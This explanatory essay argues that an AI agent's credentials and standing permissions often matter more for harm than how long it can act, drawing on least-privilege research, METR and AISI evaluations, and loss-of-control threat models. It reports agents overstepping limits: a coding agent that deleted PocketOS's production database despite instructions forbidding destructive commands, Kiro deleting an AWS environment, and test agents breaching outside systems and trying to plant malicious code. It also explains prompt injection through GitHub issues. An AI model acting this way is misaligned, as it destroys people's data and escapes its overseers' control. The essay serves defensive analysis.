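# Standing permissions, credentials and financial authority as multipliers of harm from AI agents

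## What it means to give an AI agent access

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. The model itself only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions such as editing a file, running a program, sending an email or paying an invoice. What an agent can do depends on which tools its operators connect and which passwords, keys and tokens they give it, so two agents that run on the same model can differ greatly in the damage they could do. What an agent can do also depends on its skill and on how long it can pursue a goal without losing track of it. Computer scientists have studied access for more than half a century, but attempts to measure how long an AI system can work unaided are only a few years old.

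### A coding assistant and its token

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an ordinary case in which a developer connects a coding assistant to GitHub, where programmers keep code in project folders called repositories. The assistant reaches GitHub through a tool server, a program that offers GitHub's functions as a set of tools. The developer identifies herself with a classic personal access token, which GitHub accepts in place of her password. She asks the assistant to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository. This requires two read-only tools, but her token gives the assistant about 40, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository she can access.

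Those tools are the agent's affordances. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use the word for the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that an AI system has available. A permission is narrower and authorises one operation on one resource, such as reading the issues of repository A. An agent can have a tool for merging code but lack permission to merge in a particular repository, in which case GitHub refuses the merge. The token is a credential, meaning a password, key or token that lets its holder use a whole set of permissions. GitHub checks whether the token is valid and what it covers, but not whether a request serves the summary the developer wanted.

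The size of the mismatch is easy to estimate. In a worked example, Parkinson and colleagues imagine a user with 50 repositories, 48 of them private. Count each tool in each repository as one permission, and the token carries around 2,000 of them, some 800 of which allow writing. The task needs two. (The count is crude, since some tools do not act on a repository and a user's rights vary from one repository to the next.)

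Even 2,000 may be too low. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause the deployment to do, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. Suppose the assistant can also run commands on the developer's laptop, and a forgotten file there holds the key to her employer's cloud account. The account is now within the assistant's effective authority, though nobody decided to grant it. A tool server that keeps its own tokens widens the gap between what was granted and what the assistant can do, because the server can act with the full scope of those tokens. Parkinson and colleagues, whose paper is about measuring privilege, list how to account for all this soundly as an open research question.

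Exposure, which security professionals call "blast radius", is the largest loss that an agent's effective authority allows. Counting permissions is a poor way to estimate it. If the 48 private repositories hold abandoned hobby projects, the exposure is small, but if one of them holds the code that a bank's customers install, that repository may account for nearly all of it. Exposure also depends on which abilities an agent has in combination. An agent that reads private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out has the means to leak secrets, but it would lack them if any of the three were missing. Parkinson and colleagues call this "a property of what is held together, not of any single call". Exposure measures how bad the worst case is, not how likely it is, so an agent with a huge exposure may work for years without incident.

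### Whose identity, and for how long

The assistant in the example acts under its user's identity, so it has all the rights she has accumulated over the years, and GitHub attributes its actions to her account. If the agent has its own identity instead, an administrator can give it fewer rights than any employee has, identify its actions in the logs, and shut it off without locking a person out. Microsoft's security guidance of July 2026, which Parkinson and colleagues cite, recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity with a specific scope.

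A separate identity does not make access narrow, though. A general-purpose agent may summarise issues and later repair a failing build, so a single set of permissions that covers all its tasks will be broader than any one task requires. The developer could replace her token with one that can only read a single repository, but the agent's next task requires writing code, and the one after that may require a different repository.

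Time is a separate matter from identity. The token stays in force when the summary is finished, so its permissions are standing permissions: they persist between tasks, whether or not anyone is using them. Under just-in-time access, the system issues a permission when a task needs it and withdraws it when the task ends. In the worked example, an assistant repairing a build first reads the code to find the fault, then obtains permission to write, pushes its fix and gives the permission back six minutes later. (This is an illustration from a short simulation, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether real agents would behave so thriftily.)

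An agent that has read a private file still has the contents in its working text after the permission ends, and it can leak them if it then gains a way to publish. For this reason, Parkinson and colleagues' scheme treats a session as having touched private data until someone discards all of the session's memory. Just-in-time access also does little to stop operations that take seconds, such as copying out a confidential document, because a twenty-minute permission leaves ample time for them.

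### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The developer's token breaks the principle of least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated it in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", a 1975 survey written when many people shared one large machine. They wrote that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They added that the rule helps investigators, who have fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

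Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for limiting a program's privileges assumes only that the program can make mistakes, not that it is hostile. A developer can likewise want to give an AI agent a narrower token without holding any view about whether language models have aims of their own. Since 1975, though, it has become harder to work out in advance what access a program needs, because an agent's job depends on what its user types next, whereas a payroll program does the same thing every month.

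Saltzer and Schroeder's rule also protects against a subtler failure, which the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988 as the "confused deputy". In his account, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) that kept usage statistics in a system directory. The operators had therefore given the compiler permission to write there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

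Nobody had broken into anything, and the compiler's permissions worked as the operators had set them. The compiler acted for both the company and the customer, but when it opened a file, it did not distinguish whose authority it was using. As a result, it used the company's authority to carry out the customer's request.

An agent that reads untrusted text is open to the same trick, and the fault is harder to fix. A programmer could repair the compiler by checking one file name against the customer's own rights. An agent's language model receives the user's request, a web page and the text of a GitHub issue as one run of words, with no reliable marker of which words come from someone entitled to give orders. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Anyone can open an issue on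 a typical public repository. If an issue contains an instruction to copy the user's private code somewhere public, the assistant with the classic token has the authority to do it. Researchers reported an attack along these lines in 2025.

In their threat model, Parkinson and colleagues treat the model and everything in its context as potentially adversarial, and trust components outside it, such as the service that issues credentials and GitHub's own checks. On that view, it hardly matters when setting limits whether an agent misbehaves by mistake or because an outsider steered it, since in both cases it can do only what its effective authority allows.

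### How long an agent can keep going

A single tool call can do harm, but plenty of harmful projects would take many steps, with errors to notice and repair on the way. The usual yardstick for this is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually half the time. The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, starts with people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large suite, most of it software work. It then has the AI agent attempt the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

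p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t)),

where t is the human time, p is the agent's chance of success, and a and b are numbers that the fit supplies for each agent. The 50% horizon is the t at which p equals one half, which works out as e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is shorter, because an agent succeeds more reliably on shorter tasks.

An agent's time horizon is measured in the hours a human would need for a task, so an agent with a four-hour horizon may finish such a task much sooner. The horizon is therefore an indirect measure of how long the agent can act coherently.

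In May 2026 METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 16 hours or more, meaning that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. At 80% success, the model's time horizon was about four hours. On 20 November 2026 METR published a newer assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title ends "and are getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on tasks whose answers a computer can check,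 but lagged on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

Any time horizon given in hours should be read with a wide margin of error. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) calculated that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum analysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 16-hour estimate could mean anything from 7 to 37 hours. The estimated doubling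 time was much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

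Benchmark hours may not resemble working hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the company's agents performed on its own research tasks. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. That is fast improvement, but it means the agents had even odds of success on tasks of around two to four hours at best, well short of 16. They also succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for the systems that serve models to users (25%).

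In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses company data to estimate the 80% time horizon on real work. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam attributes part of the gap to METR measuring task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, when a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times, which he attributes to the messiness of real work, since benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong.

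The disagreement over how long agents can act coherently matters more for some harms than for others. Publishing a developer's private code takes a handful of tool calls, so an agent whose horizon is Naam's 9 minutes could do it as well as one whose horizon is 16 hours, and access decides the outcome. If a plan begins with little access and the agent has to gain more step by step while people are watching, an agent that can stay coherent for only ten minutes will probably not get far. To prevent loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system), Stix and colleagues focus on restricting affordances and permissions, because researchers still understand too little about how a model's abilities and inclinations contribute. But they also acknowledge that a sufficiently able agent might talk its way into permissions that nobody meant to give it.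 In that case, how long it could act coherently would determine how much access it gained.

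## Why access can matter more than how long an agent can act

Two short formulas help separate the effect of an agent's access on harm from the effect of how long it can act. Their numbers are invented, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is, but they show which assumptions lead to the conclusion that access can matter more.

### When access removes steps

Suppose a harmful outcome takes n steps, and an agent succeeds at each step with probability p. Its chance of completing all of them is

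p^n.

An intruder who wants a company's customer records has to find a way into the network, steal a password, move from machine to machine and work out where the records are. An agent that the company has connected to the customer database can skip all of that. If access granted in advance removes k of the steps, the chance rises to

p^(n−k).

The table works this out for an outcome that takes 32 steps, with access that removes 30 of them.

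| Success rate at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps | Chance of finishing the 2 that remain | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.4% | 81% | 24-fold |
| 0.95 | 19% | 90% | 4.7-fold |
| 0.99 | 72.5% | 98% | 1.4-fold |

Access raises the chance of success by a factor of 1/p^k, which shrinks as agents become more reliable. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would probably finish the whole attack anyway, so access mainly saves it work. In percentage points, the gain is largest at a per-step success rate of about 0.91, where access raises the chance from 5% to 83%. Broad access therefore adds the most risk when an agent can usually complete two steps but rarely thirty-two in a row.

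The formula also relates access to endurance. Cutting a chain from 32 steps to 2 helps an agent as much as a sixteenfold increase, or four doublings, in the number of steps it can complete at a given success rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates from METR's data that the length of software task leading models complete with 80% success has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, if steps stand in for hours of work, agents without the access in the table would take about 17 months to reach the same odds of success.

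The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the agent gets one try at each. Dropping any of these assumptions changes the answer a good deal. If an agent with a success rate of 0.90 per step can try every step twice, its rate per step rises to 0.99, and its chance of finishing the full chain rises from 3.4% to 72.5%. Access therefore matters much less for an agent that can retry failed steps. It also matters less if some runs go better than others. Suppose an agent's success rate per step is 0.99 in half of its runs and 0.81 in the other half. The average is still 0.90, but the agent finishes the full chain 36% of the time.

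When steps differ in difficulty, the effect of access depends on which steps it removes. If a task has 31 easy steps, each with a 99% success rate, and one hard step with a 10% success rate, the agent finishes it 7% of the time. Access that removes only the hard step raises that figure to 73%, while access that removes 30 of the easy steps raises it to 10%. A single credential can therefore matter a great deal if it replaces the step the agent is most likely to fail.

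The formula also assumes that the agent, or someone steering it, is trying to cause the harm. For accidents, the number of steps hardly matters. An agent won't carry out a 32-step burglary by mistake, but it can delete the wrong folder in a single step if it has permission to.

### How much an agent can destroy before someone stops it

The other formula concerns the size of the loss:

loss = min(V, r × T),

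where V is the exposure, r is the rate at which the agent does damage, and T is the time until someone stops it. The loss is whichever is smaller: everything within the agent's reach, or as much of it as the agent gets through in the time available.

Suppose an agent starts wrongly deleting 1,000 records a minute from a store of 600,000. If someone stops it after 30 minutes, 30,000 records are gone. The agent would need ten hours to empty the store, so the loss depends on how long it runs. Stopping it after 15 minutes would halve the loss, but if the store were half the size, 30 minutes would still delete 30,000 records.

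Now suppose the agent can delete the whole store with one call. All 600,000 records are gone in about a second, whether the engineer on duty responds in 30 seconds or 30 minutes. Only limiting the number of records the agent could reach would have reduced the loss. If it could reach just 6,000, its instant deletion would do less damage than the slow one did.

If V/r, the time the agent would need to destroy everything within its reach, is shorter than people's reaction time, the loss depends on how much the agent can reach. Otherwise, the loss depends on how long it acts, and the agent's endurance matters only if it would lose track of its task before anyone stepped in.

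Access affects how fast an agent can cause harm as well as how much is exposed. An agent that can only delete records one by one may have the same exposure as an agent that can delete the whole store in one call, and the difference between them may be a single permission. The number of agents also matters. If one agent deleting records one by one can remove 5% of the store in 30 minutes, ten copies working at once would remove half of it in that time.

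Two simplifications make the claim about access look stronger than it is. The formula treats exposure as fixed, although an agent that runs for longer may gain more access. It also counts immediate losses but leaves out whether people can recover them.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

AISI has built a test, "The Last Ones", that resembles the chain in the first formula. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones and include scouting the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials and moving between machines. The network has about 20 machines in four separate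 zones.

AISI gives the agent a foothold in the network at the start, so it has already removed the steps needed to get in. An agent that worked for the company and held the database password could skip most of the others and would need only to read the data and send it out. (The figure of 30 removed steps is an assumption about such an agent. AISI did not measure it.)

In 2026 AISI published results for several models, each given up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per run.

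| Model | AISI's report | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 steps on average; no complete run in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 steps on average; 3 complete runs in 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April and May | about 22 steps on average; 2 complete runs in 10 at first, then 3 in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 complete runs in 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | July | level with Claude Opus 4.5, a model of November 2025 |
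| DeepSeek V4-Pro | July | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The April figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and its average comes from a chart The Decoder reproduced. The results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, open-weight models that anyone can download and run, come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

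If every step were equally hard, the older version of Mythos Preview, which finished 3 runs in 10, would have a success rate of 96.3% per step, and the newer version, which finished 6 in 10, would have a rate of 98.4%. With access that left only two steps, they would finish 93% and 97% of the time, so the newer version would lose most of its twofold advantage. These estimates are imprecise because with only ten runs, a model that finishes 3 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

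The results also suggest that the steps are not equally hard. If they were, and a run ended at its first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 0.953 per step. Opus 4.6 should then have finished roughly two runs in ten, but it finished none. That could be bad luck, with a chance of about one in eleven, but GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern, matching Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalling. If a few steps stop most agents, a credential that replaced one of those steps would help more than the formula suggests.

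Assuming a single try is unrealistic for this test, because a model that fails at a step can spend more of its budget on it. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An attacker can also start over. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, and an attacker with a 30% chance on each run has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs.

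People often monitor real networks, and a failed attempt there may end the attack. This would lower the odds of completing a long chain of steps, possibly by a lot, but an agent using a password the company gave it would look like an employee doing her job. Granted access therefore probably matters more on a defended network than on AISI's.

On AISI's short tasks, which test one skill at a time, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the closed model Opus 4.6, but on the long attack simulations it did only as well as the older Opus 4.5, also a closed model. One explanation is that GLM-5.2 has the skills but can't keep a long plan together. If so, access that shortened the attack would make it about as dangerous as Opus 4.6. But AISI considers the simulation results weaker evidence than the short-task results, and it couldn't tell whether a model stalls because it can't do a particular step or because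 it loses track of the plan.

### The case for acting on access

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, published by Stix and colleagues in November 2025, begins with the term "loss of control" because official definitions differ on whether people must be unable to regain control or need only lose the ability to direct a system reliably. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. They could estimate an economic cost for only the 12 that were concrete enough, and the estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion.

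They sort events into three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm or inconvenience that people can easily contain. Examples are a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. "Bounded loss of control" covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict loss of control" covers permanent harm to humanity as a whole, such as extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted threshold from a US government assessment of national risks. Eight of the 12 scenarios count as bounded and four as strict.

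Their chart plots each scenario by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). They found so little literature on persistence that they used the same cost estimate for both, so the chart can't separate a huge loss that is over in a minute from one that goes on for years. The argument over whether access matters more than endurance depends on that distinction, and they list it among the questions for further research.

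Their reasons for focusing on access are mostly practical. Regulators might prefer to restrict the abilities that lead to loss of control, but researchers don't agree on what those abilities are. For example, two leading official documents both list deception and self-replication, but only one lists persuasion and hacking. Researchers also disagree about what each ability involves, such as whether an AI system would need to copy itself to escape control. Nobody knows at what level an ability becomes dangerous, or how several moderate abilities might add up.

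Organisations can already decide where they deploy a system and what it can reach. Stix and colleagues use "deployment context" to mean both the setting and the job. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army is in the same setting as one that helps to choose targets, but the risk is very different. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes contexts, and say that some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, should be ruled out whatever the safeguards. For every affordance, they advise asking whether the task needs it and what else the system could do with it, and then using permissions to narrow it further. For example, an email tool that an agent needs only for reading messages need not be able to send them.

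All this shows that access is easier to control than ability. It doesn't show that access contributes more to catastrophe, and Stix and colleagues don't claim that it does.

*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* proposes a method for deciding which permissions to cut. An organisation, such as an intelligence agency, first runs the AI system on a benchmark that resembles the system's real job. It then looks at the wrong answers and works out what access the system would need to cause harm by acting on them. Finally, it restricts that access and leaves alone whatever the correct answers require. The method can only find harms that show up as mistakes on the benchmark, so it would miss a system that answered correctly during testing and behaved differently afterwards.

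Stix and colleagues concede two limits to their approach. Restricting an AI system's access also makes it less useful, so economic and strategic pressure to loosen the restrictions will grow as systems improve. A sufficiently able agent might also persuade people to give it more access, or get round the restrictions in a way nobody has foreseen.

### From vulnerable to lost

Because of these limits, Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a highly capable AI system has, or could obtain, enough resources, access and ability to cause loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. People might create this state by giving such a system broad access in a high-stakes setting, or the system might create it by getting round its restrictions. The trigger would be a malfunction, which might be misalignment, meaning that the system's goals differ from what people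 intended, or a "pure malfunction", meaning some other fault.

They then argue that most paths out of this state end in loss of control. Even if researchers solved misalignment, systems would have to run for their whole working lives without a serious fault. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the study, points out that no complex technology has ever met that standard. Each change in a system's abilities, access or setting alters the risk and is therefore another "roll of the dice".

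If the chance of disaster is h every year, the chance of getting through N years without one is (1 − h)^N, which falls towards zero as N grows. Disaster therefore becomes almost certain eventually, but that can take a long time. At 1% a year, it takes 69 years for the chance of disaster to reach one half. The conclusion also depends on the risk persisting. If it started at 1% and halved every year as people fixed faults and improved their controls, the total chance of disaster would never exceed 2%.

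The risk grows with the number of systems. If 1,000 separate systems each had a 0.1% chance of causing disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. But this applies only if each system could cause loss of control by itself, and very few deployments are likely to come near that.

The link between a malfunction and loss of control is weaker. Stix and colleagues compare the state of vulnerability to a powder keg and a malfunction to the spark. Their example of a pure malfunction comes from early GPT models, which could not process a certain rare string of characters and, when asked about it, explained the word "distribute" instead. A fault like that in an agent with broad access could certainly destroy a database, but it is much harder to see how it could keep a system running while people tried to shut it down. Access may remove most of the steps to loss of control,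 but the system would still have to complete the rest, and a random fault will rarely make it do so. Misalignment is a more plausible cause, because a misaligned system might pursue its goal consistently.

Stix and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that people should assume a vulnerable world is unsafe because nobody can prove in advance that it is safe. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to deploy, but it doesn't show that disaster will follow, and they don't estimate how likely disaster is. Their advice suggests that disaster is avoidable, since they recommend holding loss of control in suspension, perhaps indefinitely, with threat modelling, testing, monitoring and emergency plans. Operators can also withdraw a system's access, which would end the vulnerability unless the system could regain it.

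### The case for limiting how long agents act

Osogami (2025), a researcher at IBM, argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that regulators should instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person has to step in. He objects that existing rules often judge how dangerous a model is by the computation used to train it, which misses agents that get much of their ability from computation at the time of use, when they search through possible plans. Actions are also easy to count, while warning signs in the outside world are hard to rely on because nobody knows what the world looks like just before a global catastrophe.

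Osogami argues that designers can prevent agents from taking actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. He considers each remaining action harmless alone, and a few in combination probably harmless too, but says nobody can be sure about thousands or millions of actions that an agent has optimised towards a goal. He would therefore let agents take T actions in a row only when there is good evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. An agent that reached the limit could consult a person and continue under supervision. Osogami accepts that length is "not a direct proxy for risk", but points out that an agent with more steps can bring about more outcomes, including dangerous ones.

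The proposal depends on access control, since it works only if someone has already removed any single action that is dangerous on its own. Osogami would have developers submit a list of permitted actions to the regulator along with the limit on length, and he says an agent is not fit for deployment if its range of actions is too open-ended for anyone to check each action. Taken literally, that would rule out any coding assistant that can run commands on a developer's laptop, because one command can start a script that does a thousand things.

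The rule for extending the limit is also hard to apply. The GitHub assistant that Parkinson and colleagues describe has about 40 tools, so just five actions can form more than 100 million different sequences, even without counting the different inputs to each tool. No one can test them all. A good record on 31-step sequences is also weak evidence about an attack that sends the data out on step 32. Osogami extends the idea to groups of agents by counting all of their actions together, but he has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance.

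Still, a limit of ten actions would prevent an agent from completing a 32-step attack without a person checking its actions along the way. It would not stop the agent that already had the database password, which needs only two actions. Limits on length work best when access is narrow, because an agent with narrow access needs more steps to cause harm.

How long an agent can act seems to matter more when the harm has to last. People respond to damage by restoring backups, cancelling credentials, rebuilding systems and pursuing whoever was responsible. An agent trying to keep them out of power would have to keep overcoming all of these responses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists access and persistence as separate conditions for an existential catastrophe caused by an autonomous AI system. In its illustrative sequence, a hazard has real effects, the effects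 spread, attempts to intervene fail, a catastrophe follows, and recovery fails. The paper argues that each link needs its own evidence, and that a severe disaster isn't necessarily permanent, since people live in many places and can adapt. The loss formula covers only the early part of this sequence.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, also give weight to autonomy, on the ground that it multiplies the consequences of any single malfunction. But their autonomy scale combines how long a system can act with what it can access. A system reaches the second-highest level by working for long periods with delegated authority over outside actions, and the highest by being able to acquire resources, create further agents or change its own deployment. A system that scores highly has more of both, so the scale can't show which one multiplies the consequences.

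Harm can also last without any agent working to sustain it. Two of the 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues priced involve engineered pandemics, and a disease keeps spreading without further help (although creating one would take many steps). Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower route, in which people gradually hand over important decisions to AI systems until they can no longer realistically take them back. No single agent needs a long time horizon for that to happen. The danger comes from authority that people granted and never withdrew, which is a form of standing permission.

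### Access that nobody granted

Besides using the access that operators give them, agents in 2026 reached systems that nobody had given them access to. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during separate tests. Agents also reached the Australian Medicare portal.

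An opinion piece, Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, contrasts the cases at the two companies. OpenAI's model reportedly found and used a previously unknown flaw, whereas Anthropic's models got out because the test environment was set up incorrectly, and then met weak passwords and services that required no password. The piece concludes that an agent's authority, rather than its intelligence, is what matters now. That fits Anthropic's case well, since the testers had in effect granted access without knowing it, but it fits OpenAI's less well, because the model's skill turned a little access into a lot.

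AISI also had an incident, in one cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Unless Mythos 5 also accounted for most of the runs, this suggests that agents with much the same task and access can use that access very differently.

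These cases weaken the claim about access if access means only what people grant. An agent that can find its own way past a barrier can reach more than its permissions suggest. The claim holds up better if access means effective authority, which includes whatever the agent can reach through flaws and forgotten passwords. But effective authority depends partly on the agent's skill and on how long it keeps looking, so access and endurance can no longer be weighed against each other as separate causes.

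Even very skilled agents need some initial access. OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Astra model can, "with the right tools and access", find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Mythos 5 could act on the live internet only because it had a route there. The access that operators grant a weaker agent nearly determines what is at risk, but a stronger agent can use its access to gain more, so the damage depends much more on how soon somebody notices. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it.

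## Production systems and cloud administration

Many companies run their software on computers rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google. The live version that customers use is the production system, and engineers usually keep a separate copy, the staging environment, for testing. Engineers create, change and delete cloud resources, such as databases and disks, and the permissions over them by sending requests to an interface called the control plane. A customer's online car booking adds one record to a database, while a single control-plane request can delete the whole database, including every booking.

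### From reading data to granting permissions

Control-plane powers differ greatly in how much harm their misuse can do. In a rough ranking, reading data is the least harmful because it damages nothing, although nobody can take back what an agent has read and passed on. Changing data is usually worse. People notice a missing database within minutes, but a wrong account number can go unnoticed for weeks, and by then the backups contain it too. Deleting storage destroys everything in it at once, but a company with a good backup loses only what changed since the last copy. If the same credential can also delete the backups, the company may have nothing to restore from.

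The power to grant permissions, to oneself or to others, ranks highest because its holder can obtain all the other powers. Suppose an agent's credential only lets it assign roles in the company's cloud account. The agent couldn't open a customer record, but it could make itself an administrator with one request and read, change or delete anything there with the next. Its effective authority therefore includes everything it could grant as well as everything it holds.

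Permissions an agent grants can also outlast the credential it used to grant them. If the agent creates a second identity with administrator rights, cancelling the agent's key does not revoke that identity's access. The agent could also remove an engineer's access before the engineer can cancel the key.

The ranking has exceptions. A clinic might rather lose a day's records than see them published. Permission to read a store of passwords amounts to permission to do whatever those passwords allow. Permission to change a production program's code is similar, since whoever changes the code can use the program's credentials.

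### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, recounts that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a disk that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway.

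To do this, the agent searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that nobody at the company knew it could delete anything. The deletion took one request and nine seconds. It also erased the volume's backups, and the latest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

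Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, agrees about the token and the request. The token covered everything in the customer's account, the widest of the four kinds of access Railway offers. A person who deletes a volume through Railway's website has 48 hours to undo it, but a request sent directly to the control plane took effect immediately. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and it recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to control-plane requests.

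The formula min(V, r × T) gives how much an agent destroys before someone stops it. Here the destruction took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to react, so the loss was V, everything the token could reach. A 48-hour delay gives people time to intervene. The formula leaves out recovery, which made the difference between losing three months of records and losing a few days of normal business.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens for a single project or environment, but that its interface didn't make the choice obvious. Even a narrower token might not have helped, because it would have limited where the holder could act but, by Crane's account, not what the holder could do there. If the domains belonged to the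 production project, a token for that project alone could probably still have deleted its database.

They also differ over the agent's share of the blame. Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the way Railway stored backups. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but it ran one anyway. When Crane asked why, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible story after the fact. Abdelwahab stresses that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift, but he accepts that the token carried more access than the job needed. If the token had worked only in staging, the same guess would have deleted at most some of PocketOS's test data.

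### Amazon's argument over Kiro

The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an AWS system was down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to it. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

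Amazon confirms the interruption but blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions the engineer was working under). A spokesperson told The Stack that this role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon says the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. No published account mentions lost data. Amazon has not described how it restored the service, but afterwards it made peer review mandatory for production access.

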